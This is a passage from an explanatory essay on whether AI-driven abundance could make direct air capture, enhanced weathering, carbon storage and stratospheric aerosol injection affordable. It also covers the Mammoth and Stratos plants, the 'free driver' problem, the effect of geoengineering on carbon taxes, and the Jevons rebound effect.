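Most plants so far use a solid sorbent, a porous filter coated with chemicals called amines that bind carbon dioxide. Fans blow air through the filter until it has taken up enough of the gas. The chamber around the filter then closes, a pump removes the air, and heating to 80–120°C releases almost pure carbon dioxide, which is compressed for storage.

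The filter has to bind tightly to a gas this dilute to catch it, so releasing the gas takes a lot of heat. Van der Spek and colleagues calculate that breaking the bonds takes 1.6–2.7 billion joules per tonne of carbon dioxide, but the typical study in their review reports 9 billion joules of heat. Most of the extra heat warms the filter itself and boils off water caught along with the carbon dioxide.

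Hunter-Sellars, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential and Cost of Carbon Dioxide Removal Using Direct Air Capture*, model a plant that needs, per tonne of carbon dioxide, 11.9 billion joules of heat and 2 billion joules of electricity for its fans, pumps and compressor. If a heat pump supplied two units of heat for each unit of electricity, the plant would use about 2,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne, 18 times the minimum.

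The other main process uses a liquid. Air passes over a solution of potassium hydroxide, which turns the carbon dioxide into potassium carbonate. Calcium hydroxide then takes up the carbon and forms pellets of calcium carbonate. A kiln heats the pellets to 900°C, which releases the carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime. Adding water to the quicklime makes calcium hydroxide again. *The Hidden Energy Bill of Direct Air Capture* (Khan, 2026) reports that the best-known design burns 8.81 billion joules of natural gas (about 2,400 kilowatt-hours) per tonne of carbon dioxide. In hot, dry places, the plant can lose more than 10 tonnes of water to evaporation for each tonne of carbon dioxide it captures.

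A few companies leave out the liquid and let powdered calcium hydroxide absorb carbon dioxide on stacks of trays. Heirloom, an American company, expects the powder to be 85% used up after about three days, when it goes to the kiln. It hopes to need less than 1,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne.

Van der Spek and colleagues think that 830–1,400 kilowatt-hours may be feasible in the long run, but they find no downward trend in the figures that researchers have published so far. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours, removing about as much as people now emit would take

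40 × 10⁹ t × 2,000 kWh/t = 8 × 10¹³ kWh

or 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, two and a half times the electricity the world used in 2025. That is a steady 9 terawatts, nearly as much again as a fully electrified world would need for everything else. The solar farms would still cover less than half a percent of the world's land. Direct air capture on this scale is physically possible, but it would be one of the largest uses of energy there has ever been.

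Capturing carbon dioxide from the air would also be a wasteful use of clean power while coal plants are still running. Replacing coal power with 2,000 kilowatt-hours of solar electricity would keep about two tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, whereas a capture plant would use the same electricity to remove one. Running the plant on dirty power is even worse. At the average emissions of the American grid, generating 2,200 kilowatt-hours releases nearly 0.8 tonnes, which cancels about four-fifths of what the plant captures. This is the main reason Hunter-Sellars and colleagues estimate that removal at an early plant would cost about $2,850 per tonne on average American electricity, but only $840 in the best state.

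### What a tonne costs

The 2,000 kilowatt-hours needed to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide would cost $40 at $20 per megawatt-hour, less than half the price of power from today's average new solar farm. When Climeworks, a Swiss company, opened its Mammoth plant in Iceland in 2024, it said that removing a tonne cost closer to $1,000 than to $100. Cheap energy alone would therefore not eliminate most of the cost, so the optimists' case depends on equipment and labour becoming cheaper too.

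The most useful breakdown is from Young, McQueen and colleagues (2023), who estimated what a first plant of each kind would cost and how far that cost would fall as companies gained experience. The table gives their figures for the United States in 2024 dollars, as updated by van der Spek and colleagues.

| Process | First plant, per tonne | At a billion tonnes a year, per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Solid filter | $2,089 | $288 |
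| Liquid and kiln | $462 | $257 |
| Liquid, with electricity instead of a kiln | $1,187 | $766 |
| Magnesium oxide powder spread on land | $394 | $180 |

Equipment makes up 68% of the cost of the first solid-filter plant, or about $1,420 per tonne. If robots made the equipment ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, a tonne would still cost about $810. The remaining costs, such as energy, maintenance and new filters, would have to fall as well. Replacing filters is a large expense because air and heat damage the amines in them. In the model by Hunter-Sellars and colleagues, a filter completes a cycle every 20 minutes and needs replacing after about 15,000 cycles, or about seven months of continuous use.

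Robots would save much more by building plants than by running them. Mammoth normally needs only one person in the control room and another outside checking the equipment, according to Latitude Media's *Climeworks again launches world's largest DAC plant, this time with improvements*. Hunter-Sellars and colleagues assume that a finished plant costs 4.5 times as much as the bare equipment, because of the design, foundations, piping and wiring it needs. Machines could do most of that work and could also work in the factories that make the fans and filters.

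The cost of capital matters almost as much. Hunter-Sellars and colleagues assume that investors want a return of 12.5% a year over 20 years. At 3%, the yearly payments on the same plant would be half as large. At the 60% that investors could expect during an industrial explosion, the payments would be more than four times as large, so the fastest growth would slow the building of capture plants as well as solar farms.

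Cheap equipment would also make solar power better suited to carbon capture. Young and colleagues found that running a plant on intermittent power usually raises the cost, because expensive machines stand idle when the sun isn't shining. If the machines were cheap, owners could afford to leave them idle at night and buy electricity only when it cost least.

### Can capture follow solar's path?

People who expect capture to become cheap often point to solar power. In *How to Foster a Direct Air Capture Cost ‘Miracle’* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, 2026), Noah Deich draws lessons from solar, noting that its costs have fallen by more than 90% in 20 years. A similar fall would bring the cost of capture from $1,000 per tonne to under $100, the US Department of Energy's target.

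Whether it can happen depends on how much costs fall with each doubling of capacity. The studies that Hunter-Sellars and colleagues cite assume that equipment costs fall by 10–20% per doubling and running costs by 2.5–10%. Solar farm costs have fallen by about 34% per doubling. The plants that the two leading solid-filter companies have built are designed to capture about 45,000 tonnes a year, so reaching a billion tonnes would take a little over 14 doublings. Equipment would then cost 22% as much as now if costs fell by 10% per doubling, 4% if they fell by 20%, and 0.25% if they fell at solar's rate.

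CleanTechnica's *Why Direct Air Capture Won't Replicate the Solar Revolution* (2025) argues that the slower rates are the realistic ones. Fans, kilns and compressors are mature products, and a capture plant can't shrink the way a solar cell can, because it has to move the same enormous volume of air. Solar panels also became cheap enough to sell without subsidies, which encouraged companies to make more of them, but captured carbon dioxide has no comparable market.

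Cost forecasts have varied widely. Carbon Engineering, which develops a liquid process, estimated $94–232 per tonne in 2018, and the IEA argued in 2022 that the cost could fall below $100 by 2030, as *Mitigating anthropogenic climate change with aqueous green energy* reports. In 2023 Jan Wurzbacher, co-head of Climeworks, said that the company's prices might still be as high as $300 in 2050, according to Romm (2023). Van der Spek and colleagues find that the forecast in most studies is $200–500 once the world removes a billion tonnes a year, and they suggest that the American government raise its target.

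The sceptics have the stronger case for an economy like today's. But they assume that people will still build the plants for wages, and that costs will fall only as companies gain experience. AI-enabled abundance would lower the cost of the work from the first plant onward. The energy would still cost perhaps $25–40 per tonne, and the steel, chemicals and storage wells would add to that. A price near $100 per tonne is then plausible, but it is a guess, because it depends on how cheaply robots could make things that nobody yet makes in large numbers.

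At $288 per tonne, removing 40 billion tonnes a year would cost $11.5 trillion, nearly a tenth of world output. At $100 it would cost $4 trillion, or about 3%. Most of that spending would be foolish, since replacing a coal plant is far cheaper than removing its emissions from the air. Capture makes sense for emissions that are hard to prevent. Splitting Infinity's *Net zero, part 5* estimates that once everything easier had gone electric, gas power, cement, ammonia, aircraft and ships would still produce emissions equal to 11.4% of today's total. It puts the cost of removing them at $431 billion a year, assuming capture at around $100 per tonne.

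### Mammoth and Stratos

Real plants have removed much less carbon dioxide than they were designed to. Climeworks' first large plant, Orca, was meant to remove 3,000 tonnes a year but removed only 487 in 2022 and 1,000 in 2023. Climeworks' *2024 year in review* gives the design capacity of a larger plant, Mammoth, as 36,000 tonnes a year from 72 containers of filters. The company had installed the first 12. The filters captured less than expected in Iceland's weather, so Climeworks stopped adding containers and spent 18 months finding out why.

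*Climeworks Mammoth* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that Climeworks' Mammoth plant removed 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first half of 2026, after subtracting its own emissions, compared with 119 in the same months of 2025. Two rebuilt containers have each captured 1.37 tonnes a day for six months, which is their design rate, and the company says running costs per tonne have more than halved. The *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick and Chatterton, 2026), prepared for a carbon-credit registry, confirmed a net 82.3 tonnes for September and October 2025. These figures imply net removal of about 20 tonnes a month in early 2025, 41 that autumn and 112 in the first half of 2026.

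This is progress, but from a very low base. At its present rate, Mammoth removes about 1,350 tonnes a year, roughly what 90 Americans emit. Climeworks plans to rebuild the other ten containers by the end of the year and has given no date for the remaining 60. Even when complete, Mammoth would remove only 20,000–22,000 tonnes a year after subtracting the emissions from building and running it. A company representative says in Latitude Media's *On the ground at Climeworks' biggest DAC project* that the project could take up to ten years to make up for its associated emissions.

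The American oil company Occidental is building a much larger plant, Stratos, in West Texas. It will use the liquid process to capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year. It was due to start at the end of 2024, but the company now expects to open it at the end of 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*). Occidental's chief executive told investors that the company can't keep investing in such projects without support from regulators or other companies.

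Removing 40 billion tonnes a year would take 80,000 plants the size of Stratos. Official scenarios are far more modest. In the IEA's 2026 net-zero scenario, the world removes 2.7 billion tonnes a year in 2050. The Belfer Center's *Prospects for Direct Air Carbon Capture and Storage* describes it as ambitious for direct air capture to reach 400 million tonnes a year by then and a billion before 2060. An automated economy could build much faster. If capacity doubled every year from the opening of Stratos, it would reach 40 billion tonnes a year in a little over 16 years, provided the plants worked. Mammoth's owners were right not to build more plants to a failing design, and testing a design first would matter even more if robots could build quickly.

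### Better filters

AI might help sooner by finding better materials. Researchers already use machine learning instead of slow quantum-mechanical calculations to predict how well a material will hold carbon dioxide. This lets them screen large databases of candidates, then run more detailed simulations on the few that look best.

So far this has not produced a filter that clearly beats amines in a working plant. Van der Spek and colleagues examined 62 screening studies, most of them about cleaning factory exhaust rather than air. The studies favoured crystals such as metal-organic frameworks, because their exact structures are in databases and they are easy to simulate. But fewer than a fifth of the studies considered water, which in humid air often occupies the places where carbon dioxide should stick. There are also no published data on how any filter ages over a long period in a full-sized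 plant.

A better filter would save more money by making equipment smaller and longer-lasting than by using less energy. Halving electricity use would save $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide if electricity cost $20 per megawatt-hour. Estimates of how much carbon dioxide a cubic metre of filter can capture range from 1 to 100 tonnes a year, so faster materials could shrink the plant. Climeworks says that its next generation of filters has lasted ten times as long in the laboratory and that its new design captures four times as much in the same space, according to ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant*. The company will begin testing the design at Mammoth in early 2027. If both results held up in Icelandic weather, they would reduce the cost more than free electricity would.

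AI systems can propose materials in minutes, and robot laboratories could make and test thousands of them. Studying how the materials age takes longer. Researchers can speed up ageing with extra heat and oxygen, but they need months of exposure to real weather to check whether the accelerated test predicted the right result.

### Smokestacks and crushed rock

Carbon dioxide is easier to capture from a chimney than from the open air. It is hundreds of times more concentrated in exhaust, so the equipment can be much smaller. Romm argues that if carbon storage ever becomes practical on a large scale, it makes far more sense to attach capture equipment to existing coal and gas plants than to clean the open air. That is right as long as such plants are running. But capture at a smokestack only prevents new emissions. It can't catch what cars, aircraft and cows release, or lower the concentration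 already in the air.

Enhanced weathering speeds up a natural process that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Rain absorbs a little of the gas and becomes slightly acidic, and when it reacts with rocks such as basalt, the carbon ends up dissolved in water as bicarbonate. Rivers carry the bicarbonate to the sea, where it stays for many thousands of years. The natural process is very slow, but crushing the rock and spreading it over fields exposes far more surface to the rain.

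This suits cheap robots because nearly all the cost is in digging, grinding, hauling and spreading. Frontier, a group of companies that buys removal in advance to help start the industry, is increasingly confident that minerals spread at the surface could remove hundreds of billions of tonnes for under $80 a tonne (Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2025)). Frontier has money committed to the field, and it says many risks still need to be resolved.

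A tonne of basalt can take up at most about 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so removing 10 billion tonnes a year would need more than 30 billion tonnes of rock, a third of all the material that people now extract. Some rocks also contain nickel or chromium, which could build up in farm soil. It is also hard to measure how much carbon a field has removed, because the reaction takes years and its products wash away, whereas a capture plant can meter the gas going into its well. Cheap sensors and robot sampling would make fields easier to measure, which might help more than cheap grinding.

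### The way back to 350 parts per million

Each part per million of carbon dioxide in the air weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so today's excess over the planetary boundary of 350 ppm is

(427.7 − 350) × 7.8 ≈ 610 billion tonnes.

Removing that amount would not be enough, because land and ocean have taken up about half of what people emitted and would release some of it as the concentration in the air fell. Sea water would give off carbon dioxide, and plants would grow a little less. If the exchange works about as strongly in reverse, the world would have to remove roughly twice the excess, or 1,200 billion tonnes. The figure is approximate because the deep ocean is still absorbing carbon from past emissions, which would reduce the amount to be removed for a while. But it is close to what people have emitted since the late 1980s, when the air last held 350 ppm.

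Removing 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at 40 billion tonnes a year would take 30 years, starting only after emissions had reached zero. It would use as much electricity as the world now generates in 75 years, assuming 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. It would cost $120 trillion at $100 per tonne, or one year's world output, which a much richer world could afford over several decades. The removal would cool the planet by about half a degree, because each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide changes the temperature by only about 0.45°C.

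Companies usually store captured carbon dioxide by compressing it until it is nearly as dense as a liquid and pumping it into porous rock a kilometre or more down, under a layer that keeps it from rising. Forty billion tonnes a year would take up about ten times the volume of the oil the world now pumps. Robots could drill the wells, but the pressure from injecting the gas too fast could set off earthquakes or push salty water up into drinking supplies.

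Earlier studies suggested that nearly 12,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide could be stored underground. Gidden and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) excluded sites near towns, in earthquake zones, under protected land or in deep water, which left room for about 1,460 billion tonnes. Returning from today's level to 350 ppm would use more than 80% of that. If the world first used up its remaining carbon budget for 2°C, getting back to 350 ppm would mean removing more than 2,200 billion tonnes, about 50% more than these safer sites could hold. Carbon dioxide captured from smokestacks would also take up some of the same storage.

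The limit is a judgement about risk, like the planetary boundaries, and it could change. Better drilling and monitoring might make some of the excluded sites acceptable, especially those far out at sea. Gidden and colleagues counted only sedimentary rock, but at Mammoth, Climeworks stores the gas in basalt, where it turns to stone. Enhanced weathering needs no underground storage at all. Still, the safe storage space is small enough that every tonne people emit now, expecting their descendants to bury it, uses up space that money can't easily replace.

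### What cooling does not undo

Lowering the temperature again would end some harms fairly quickly. Heatwaves, for example, would become less frequent within years. Ice loss is harder to reverse. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Once it has lost enough height, returning to the temperature at which it began to melt would not stop the melting, and regrowing the ice would take many thousands of years. Sea level would also stay high for centuries, because heat already in the deep ocean keeps the water expanded.

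Greenland's ice sheet has a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. The Amazon may have one too. Its trees return rainwater to the air, and that water falls again on forest further inland, so losing part of the forest dries out the rest. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are, and a temperature that is safe for ten years may not be safe for a hundred. The speed of removal therefore matters, because an ice sheet responds slowly and an overshoot of 30 years might do it much less damage than one of 150. This is the best environmental argument for a large, fast, automated removal industry, since no country could build one that quickly with human labour.

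Corals respond much faster. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects 70–90% of reefs to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. Robots might replant reefs from surviving corals once the water cooled, but they could not bring back the fish and invertebrates that died out in the meantime.

Even with cheap machines, removing the carbon dioxide would take decades. If AGI arrived in the 2030s, the world would still need years to build the power supply and test the plants, more years to stop emitting, and then about 30 years to bring the concentration back to 350 ppm. Warming would stay above 1.5°C for most of that time.

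## Can reflecting sunlight hold temperatures down?

Solar geoengineering could cool the planet during the decades that carbon removal would take. In the leading method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer above the weather. Within a few weeks the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which condenses with water vapour into droplets less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Droplets of that size scatter sunlight well and send some of it back to space.

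Chimneys and ships already release several times as much sulphur dioxide as cooling the planet from the stratosphere would take, but rain washes it out of the lower air within days. No rain falls in the stratosphere, so droplets formed there stay up for about a year. Each tonne released there therefore cools the planet far more, though aircraft would have to keep adding more as the droplets sink.

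### A lesson from Pinatubo

In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 15–20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about half a degree over the next year or two. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) gives a range of 0.2–0.6°C, because natural swings in temperature make the volcano's share of the cooling hard to isolate.

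The effect of a single eruption fades before the oceans can cool fully, so annual injections would have a larger effect. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 million tonnes a year would cut the planet's heating by 2.5 watts per square metre and lower its temperature by 2°C. That is about 10 million tonnes per degree, enough to reflect half a percent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. The second degree would probably take more than the first, because larger injections make larger droplets, which reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. The figure of 10 million tonnes is also very uncertain. In an interview with Roberts (2026), *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, describes a factor-of-two disagreement on basic aerosol physics.

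Even if the true figure were twice as high, the amount of material would be tiny for the cooling it produces. Injecting 10 million tonnes a year for a century would use a billion tonnes. Getting the same cooling from carbon removal would mean taking about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air.

Marine cloud brightening works lower in the atmosphere. Ships spray fine droplets of seawater into the air, and the salt particles whiten low clouds by giving them more, smaller droplets. Australian researchers have been testing this since 2016 as a way to shade the Great Barrier Reef. The salt falls out within days and the cooling is mostly local, so the method is better suited to cooling a reef than the whole planet.

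### What a degree costs

*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) estimated that a new high-altitude tanker aircraft could deliver material for about $1,500 a tonne. Delivering 10 million tonnes a year would then cost about $15 billion annually. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gave a similar figure, $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided.

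Poulin quotes much lower estimates, from $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year. The higher estimate is close to Smith and Wagner's average for the first 15 years, when a programme would still be small. The lower estimate works out at $50 million a year, which would pay for about 33,000 tonnes of material a year at Smith and Wagner's price per tonne, far too little to cool the planet noticeably.

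The UN Environment Programme expects warming to peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century, according to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*. Holding it at 1.5°C would take 0.7–2.1°C of cooling, which would cost $13–38 billion a year. Even $38 billion is only about 0.03% of world output, so any large economy could pay for this cooling today, without higher productivity.

Injecting aerosols into the stratosphere over the tropics, where they would spread best, would require aircraft that don't exist yet, because airliners cruise at about 12 kilometres, well below the stratosphere there. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, calculate that cooling the planet by 1°C by mid-century would take a hundred or more specialised aircraft. Poulin reports estimates that the infrastructure would take two decades to develop, while *A proposal for the safety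 and controllability requirements* (2026) suggests that injection could begin within ten years. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* points out that modified versions of existing jets could work near the poles, where the stratosphere starts lower. But they would cool mainly the high latitudes.

Robots could build the fleet sooner and more cheaply. The saving would hardly matter to the United States or China, but it might matter a great deal to small states and individuals, since the 2020 cost estimate put a programme with a substantial effect beyond their reach. If cheap labour cut the cost to a tenth, or $1.8 billion a year per degree, many small states and some billionaires could afford one.

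### What better AI could add

AI would be more useful for working out what the injections would do. A full climate model can take weeks of supercomputer time to simulate a single plan. Jared Farley and colleagues have built CIDER, an emulator trained on the output of such models, which estimates the regional effects of other plans in a small fraction of the computing time, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026). Planners could use it to compare thousands of combinations of injection latitude and amount.

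An emulator also reproduces the errors of the models it was trained on. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that in some regions the models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Better models and observations could resolve some of these differences, but others come from chaotic variation in the climate, which limits how precisely anyone can forecast regional effects, even with better AI.

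Monitoring is more promising because an operator who can see a mistake can correct it. In two sets of simulations, GLENS and ARISE-SAI, an algorithm compared each year's temperatures with a target and adjusted the injections, which kept the global average close to the target. But Poulin notes that the GLENS runs produced severe regional changes in rainfall and temperature, and that cooling in ARISE-SAI was uneven, especially over the North Atlantic.

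AI could also help find a better particle. Sulphate absorbs some heat, which warms the stratosphere, and its droplets speed up reactions that destroy ozone. Mineral powders might do less of both. *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), to which researchers from the start-up Stardust contributed, measures how readily stratospheric gases stick to such minerals. Fine powders tend to clump, and clumps reflect less light and fall faster. *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) addresses this problem. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Doron Kushnir argues that engineered particles could also help scientists build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

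None of this would settle who should compensate a farmer for a failed monsoon. With enough simulations, scientists might show that the injections had made a drought twice as likely, but they could not show that this particular drought would not have happened without them. The countries running the programme would have a strong incentive to blame chance.

### Acid seas, rainfall and ozone

Reflecting sunlight does not lower carbon dioxide levels, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Shellfish and corals would have cooler water but would still find it harder to build shells and skeletons. Of the seven planetary boundaries already crossed, solar geoengineering would directly ease only part of one, climate change. It could also worsen haze, which scientists track to assess another boundary.

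Reflecting sunlight also can't restore temperature and rainfall together. Carbon dioxide warms the air in a way that suppresses rain, and a dimmer sun evaporates less water. In 2013, Simone Tilmes and colleagues compared 12 models in an extreme test that quadrupled carbon dioxide and dimmed the sun enough to cancel the extra heating. Average rainfall fell by about 4.5%. Without the dimming, it rose by about 7%, with large regional shifts in both directions. A modest programme would change rainfall much less, and it should be compared with a hotter world whose rainfall has also changed. But people in a country that ends up drier will compare their harvests with the ones they remember.

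Sulphate droplets help turn chlorine left over from CFCs into forms that attack ozone. In simulations described in the World Meteorological Organization's 2022 ozone assessment, injecting enough sulphate to cool the planet by 0.5°C over 20 years returns Antarctic ozone in spring to roughly its low levels of the 1990s. The chlorine is slowly disappearing, so injection would do less damage to ozone if it started later, but the planet would get hotter in the meantime.

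The effect on solar power looks small. Cooling the planet by one degree would reduce the sunlight it absorbs by about half a percent, and ordinary panels can use much of the light that the droplets scatter. Solar plants that focus sunlight with mirrors would lose more, because they need direct sunlight.

### If the injections stopped

If the flights ended, the droplets would be gone within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide would remain. The land and ocean surface would warm quickly, and the deep ocean would follow over centuries. If the droplets had been masking one degree of warming, perhaps two-thirds of it would return in the first decade. Temperatures would then be rising more than twice as fast as they are now, and much faster than forests can move or farmers can breed new crops.

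The danger grows as long as emissions continue. People now add about 0.2°C of warming every decade, so a programme that held the temperature steady would have to increase the amount of sulphur dioxide it used each year by 2 million tonnes every decade. After 50 years it would be offsetting 1°C of warming. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) calls this "an accumulating catastrophic tail risk". A fossil-fuelled industrial explosion would make the danger grow faster. On Binder's timetable for electricity, fossil fuels would add 0.2°C in six years instead of ten.

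Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden end is less likely than it sounds. The droplets fall slowly enough to leave some months for a restart, and any capable country that feared the warming could take over the work. Cheap aircraft would strengthen their argument, since several countries could keep spare fleets. The argument is weakest in a great war or a general economic collapse, when there might be nobody able to fly the aircraft and people would be least able to cope with rapid warming.

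Injections would have to be phased out slowly to end safely. Removing enough carbon dioxide to replace one degree of artificial cooling would take about 55 years after emissions reached zero, at 40 billion tonnes a year. Anyone who begins large-scale injections is therefore committing people not yet born to either continue them or accept the warming.

### When one country can set the temperature

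The economist Martin Weitzman argued that cheap cooling reverses the free-riding problem, in which every country does too little. When cooling costs almost nothing, the country that wants the most of it can provide it alone, and every other country has to live with the result. Gernot Wagner and Weitzman called such a country a free driver.

Imagine three countries of equal size. Northland grows more wheat in a warmer climate and wants no cooling. Midland wants 0.6°C of it, and Southland, which suffers deadly heatwaves, wants 1.5°C. Suppose that each country's yearly loss, in billions of dollars, is

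100 × (actual cooling − preferred cooling)²

so that being a whole degree away from its preference costs a country $100 billion a year. The table leaves out the cost of the flights.

| Cooling | Northland's loss | Midland's loss | Southland's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 | 225 | 261 |
| 0.7°C, the average preference | 49 | 1 | 64 | 114 |
| 1.5°C, Southland's choice | 225 | 81 | 0 | 306 |

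The three would lose least in total with 0.7°C of cooling. If Southland acts alone, they lose more in total than with no cooling. At $18 billion a year per degree, Southland would stop at 1.41°C, beyond which more cooling would cost it more than it gained. If robots cut the cost of the flights to a tenth, it would stop at 1.49°C. Southland would choose 0.7°C on its own only if cooling cost $160 billion a year per degree. At that price, the three would not need an agreement to limit cooling to 0.7°C.

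Carbon removal has the opposite problem, because Southland and other countries would each wait for the others to pay. The first degree of cooling is worth $200 billion a year to Southland, but achieving it with machines that remove carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne would cost about $4 trillion a year for 55 years.

Real countries can also bargain. Reducing the cooling from 1.5°C to 0.7°C would cost Southland $64 billion a year and save the other two $256 billion, so they could pay Southland $100 billion to hold back and all three would gain. But Southland would then learn that it can profit by threatening to cool the planet. Weitzman proposed that countries decide by a supermajority vote, which would work only if the outvoted countries complied. Northland could also release a powerful greenhouse gas to cancel the cooling, but both countries would then spend money counteracting each other, and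 neither could safely win.

A free driver could not act in secret. Smith and Wagner expected about 4,000 flights in the first year, rising by 4,000 each year, by airliner-sized aircraft operating from bases in many countries. Other countries could deter a programme once they had detected it, Smith told Physics World. Only the United States and China could carry out large-scale injection over the objections of others, according to the Salata Institute's *New paper*, a summary of the study by Horton and colleagues. SRM360's *Unilateral deployment* argues that even powerful countries would face constraints that weaken their reasons to act alone. *The Geoengineering Put* suggests that the threat of unilateral action could lead other countries to coordinate before a vulnerable one acts.

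These are good reasons to doubt that a small country will seize control soon, but they depend on aircraft being large, conspicuous and few. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner consider a programme in which private groups release huge numbers of small balloons instead. If cheap robots made and launched the balloons, a government might have to shut down thousands of launch sites in many countries to stop them. Abundance could raise the number of possible free drivers from two to dozens.

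### The effect on carbon taxes

Many people fear that the prospect of cheap cooling will make governments less willing to cut emissions. In *Mirage on the horizon*, Acemoglu and Rafey (2023) show that this could happen even if the government cares only about the public good and the technology works perfectly.

In the model, firms decide whether to invest in clean technology before they know the carbon tax. The government then sets the tax equal to the damage that one more tonne of carbon would do. It would like to promise a higher tax, because each firm's investment makes clean technology cheaper for firms that invest later. But firms know that once they have invested, the government has no reason to keep that promise.

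Suppose that total damage is *S*²/2, where *S* is the excess carbon in the air. One more unit then does damage of *S*, and the carbon tax equals that damage. If firms invest only when they expect a tax of at least 100, carbon builds up until *S* reaches 100, and total damage is 5,000. Now suppose solar geoengineering halves the damage from any given amount of carbon, to *S*²/4. The next unit does damage of only *S*/2, so carbon has to reach 200 before the tax reaches 100 and firms invest. Total damage is then 200²/4, or 10,000, twice what it was without the technology.

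This doubling depends on how steeply damage rises. Carbon removal is less harmful in the model because emissions rise only until total damage returns to its original level. When Acemoglu and Rafey fitted a fuller version of the model to world emissions and standard estimates of climate damage, carbon removal probably made people better off, while solar geoengineering raised emissions and made people worse off.

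The result applies most where clean technology needs a carbon tax to compete. If AI and robots made solar power cheaper than coal everywhere, power companies would choose it regardless of the carbon tax they expected. Clean cement, clean jet fuel and carbon removal would still depend on policy, so the prospect of artificial cooling could still delay them. A government that could bind its successors to a carbon price would avoid the problem, but few have managed to, and Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014.

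Supporters of research reply that they have never offered cooling as a replacement for emission cuts. The Centre for Climate Repair's *Royal Society releases report on solar radiation modification* (2025) presents it as one of "several tools used to reduce climate-related risks", and says that emissions still have to fall. Some evidence supports them. In a German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, people who had learned about aerosol injection bought more carbon offsets. But the result is weak evidence of how companies would choose a factory for the next 30 years, and researchers' good intentions don't change what those companies expect. A better reply is that governments have kept carbon taxes low for decades for reasons other than geoengineering, so staying ignorant of the technology may do little to protect emission cuts.

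### Start-ups, bans and missing rules

Private companies have moved ahead of governments. Stardust, a US-Israeli start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The American company Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. Its founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". When the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details in 2025, the company disclosed that it had released about a tenth of a ton in total. One degree of cooling would take roughly 100 million times that amount every year.

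Public research projects have had more trouble running outdoor experiments. Harvard scientists gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after Indigenous groups and environmentalists opposed a test flight over Sweden. The same year, the city council of Alameda in California stopped a cloud-brightening test that it had first learned about from a newspaper. Britain is now trying a more open approach. Its research agency ARIA is spending £57 million on 26 projects, including a few small outdoor experiments. In Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, Shuchi Talati warns that relying too heavily on models can create false confidence, which is a reason both to run such experiments and to set rules for them.

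After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, the country announced in 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida in 2025, and Poulin counts more than 44 proposed bans in American states. Some of these bills came from the false belief that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. State bans can stop only local launches, so another country could still change the temperature in Florida.

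International rules are much more limited. A 1977 treaty forbids hostile uses of environmental modification, and in 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention made a non-binding request that governments refrain from large-scale geoengineering. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither. Campaigners for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want governments to rule out the technology, and hundreds of researchers have signed their call to end public funding for it.

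Others think it is too late to refuse. More than 250 people from six continents met behind closed doors in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the meeting as a hesitant coming-out for a field still divided over money, governance and deployment. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments have begun to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. They are the two governments that could act over everyone else's objections, but neither has the aircraft to do so yet. Agreeing on limits would be easier now than after one of them does.

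## Does growth in use cancel the gains?

Artificial cooling has to increase for as long as emissions continue, and the other remedies have a similar weakness. Solar farms, mines and capture plants built for present demand will be too small if demand keeps rising, and cheaper, more efficient production helps raise demand.

### Jevons and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, though many people hoped they would make it last longer. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds since 1830, yet by 1863 their total coal use had risen tenfold, because people bought so much more iron once it was cheaper. Economists now call such extra use the rebound effect. If it outweighs the original saving, so that total use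 rises, they call it backfire.

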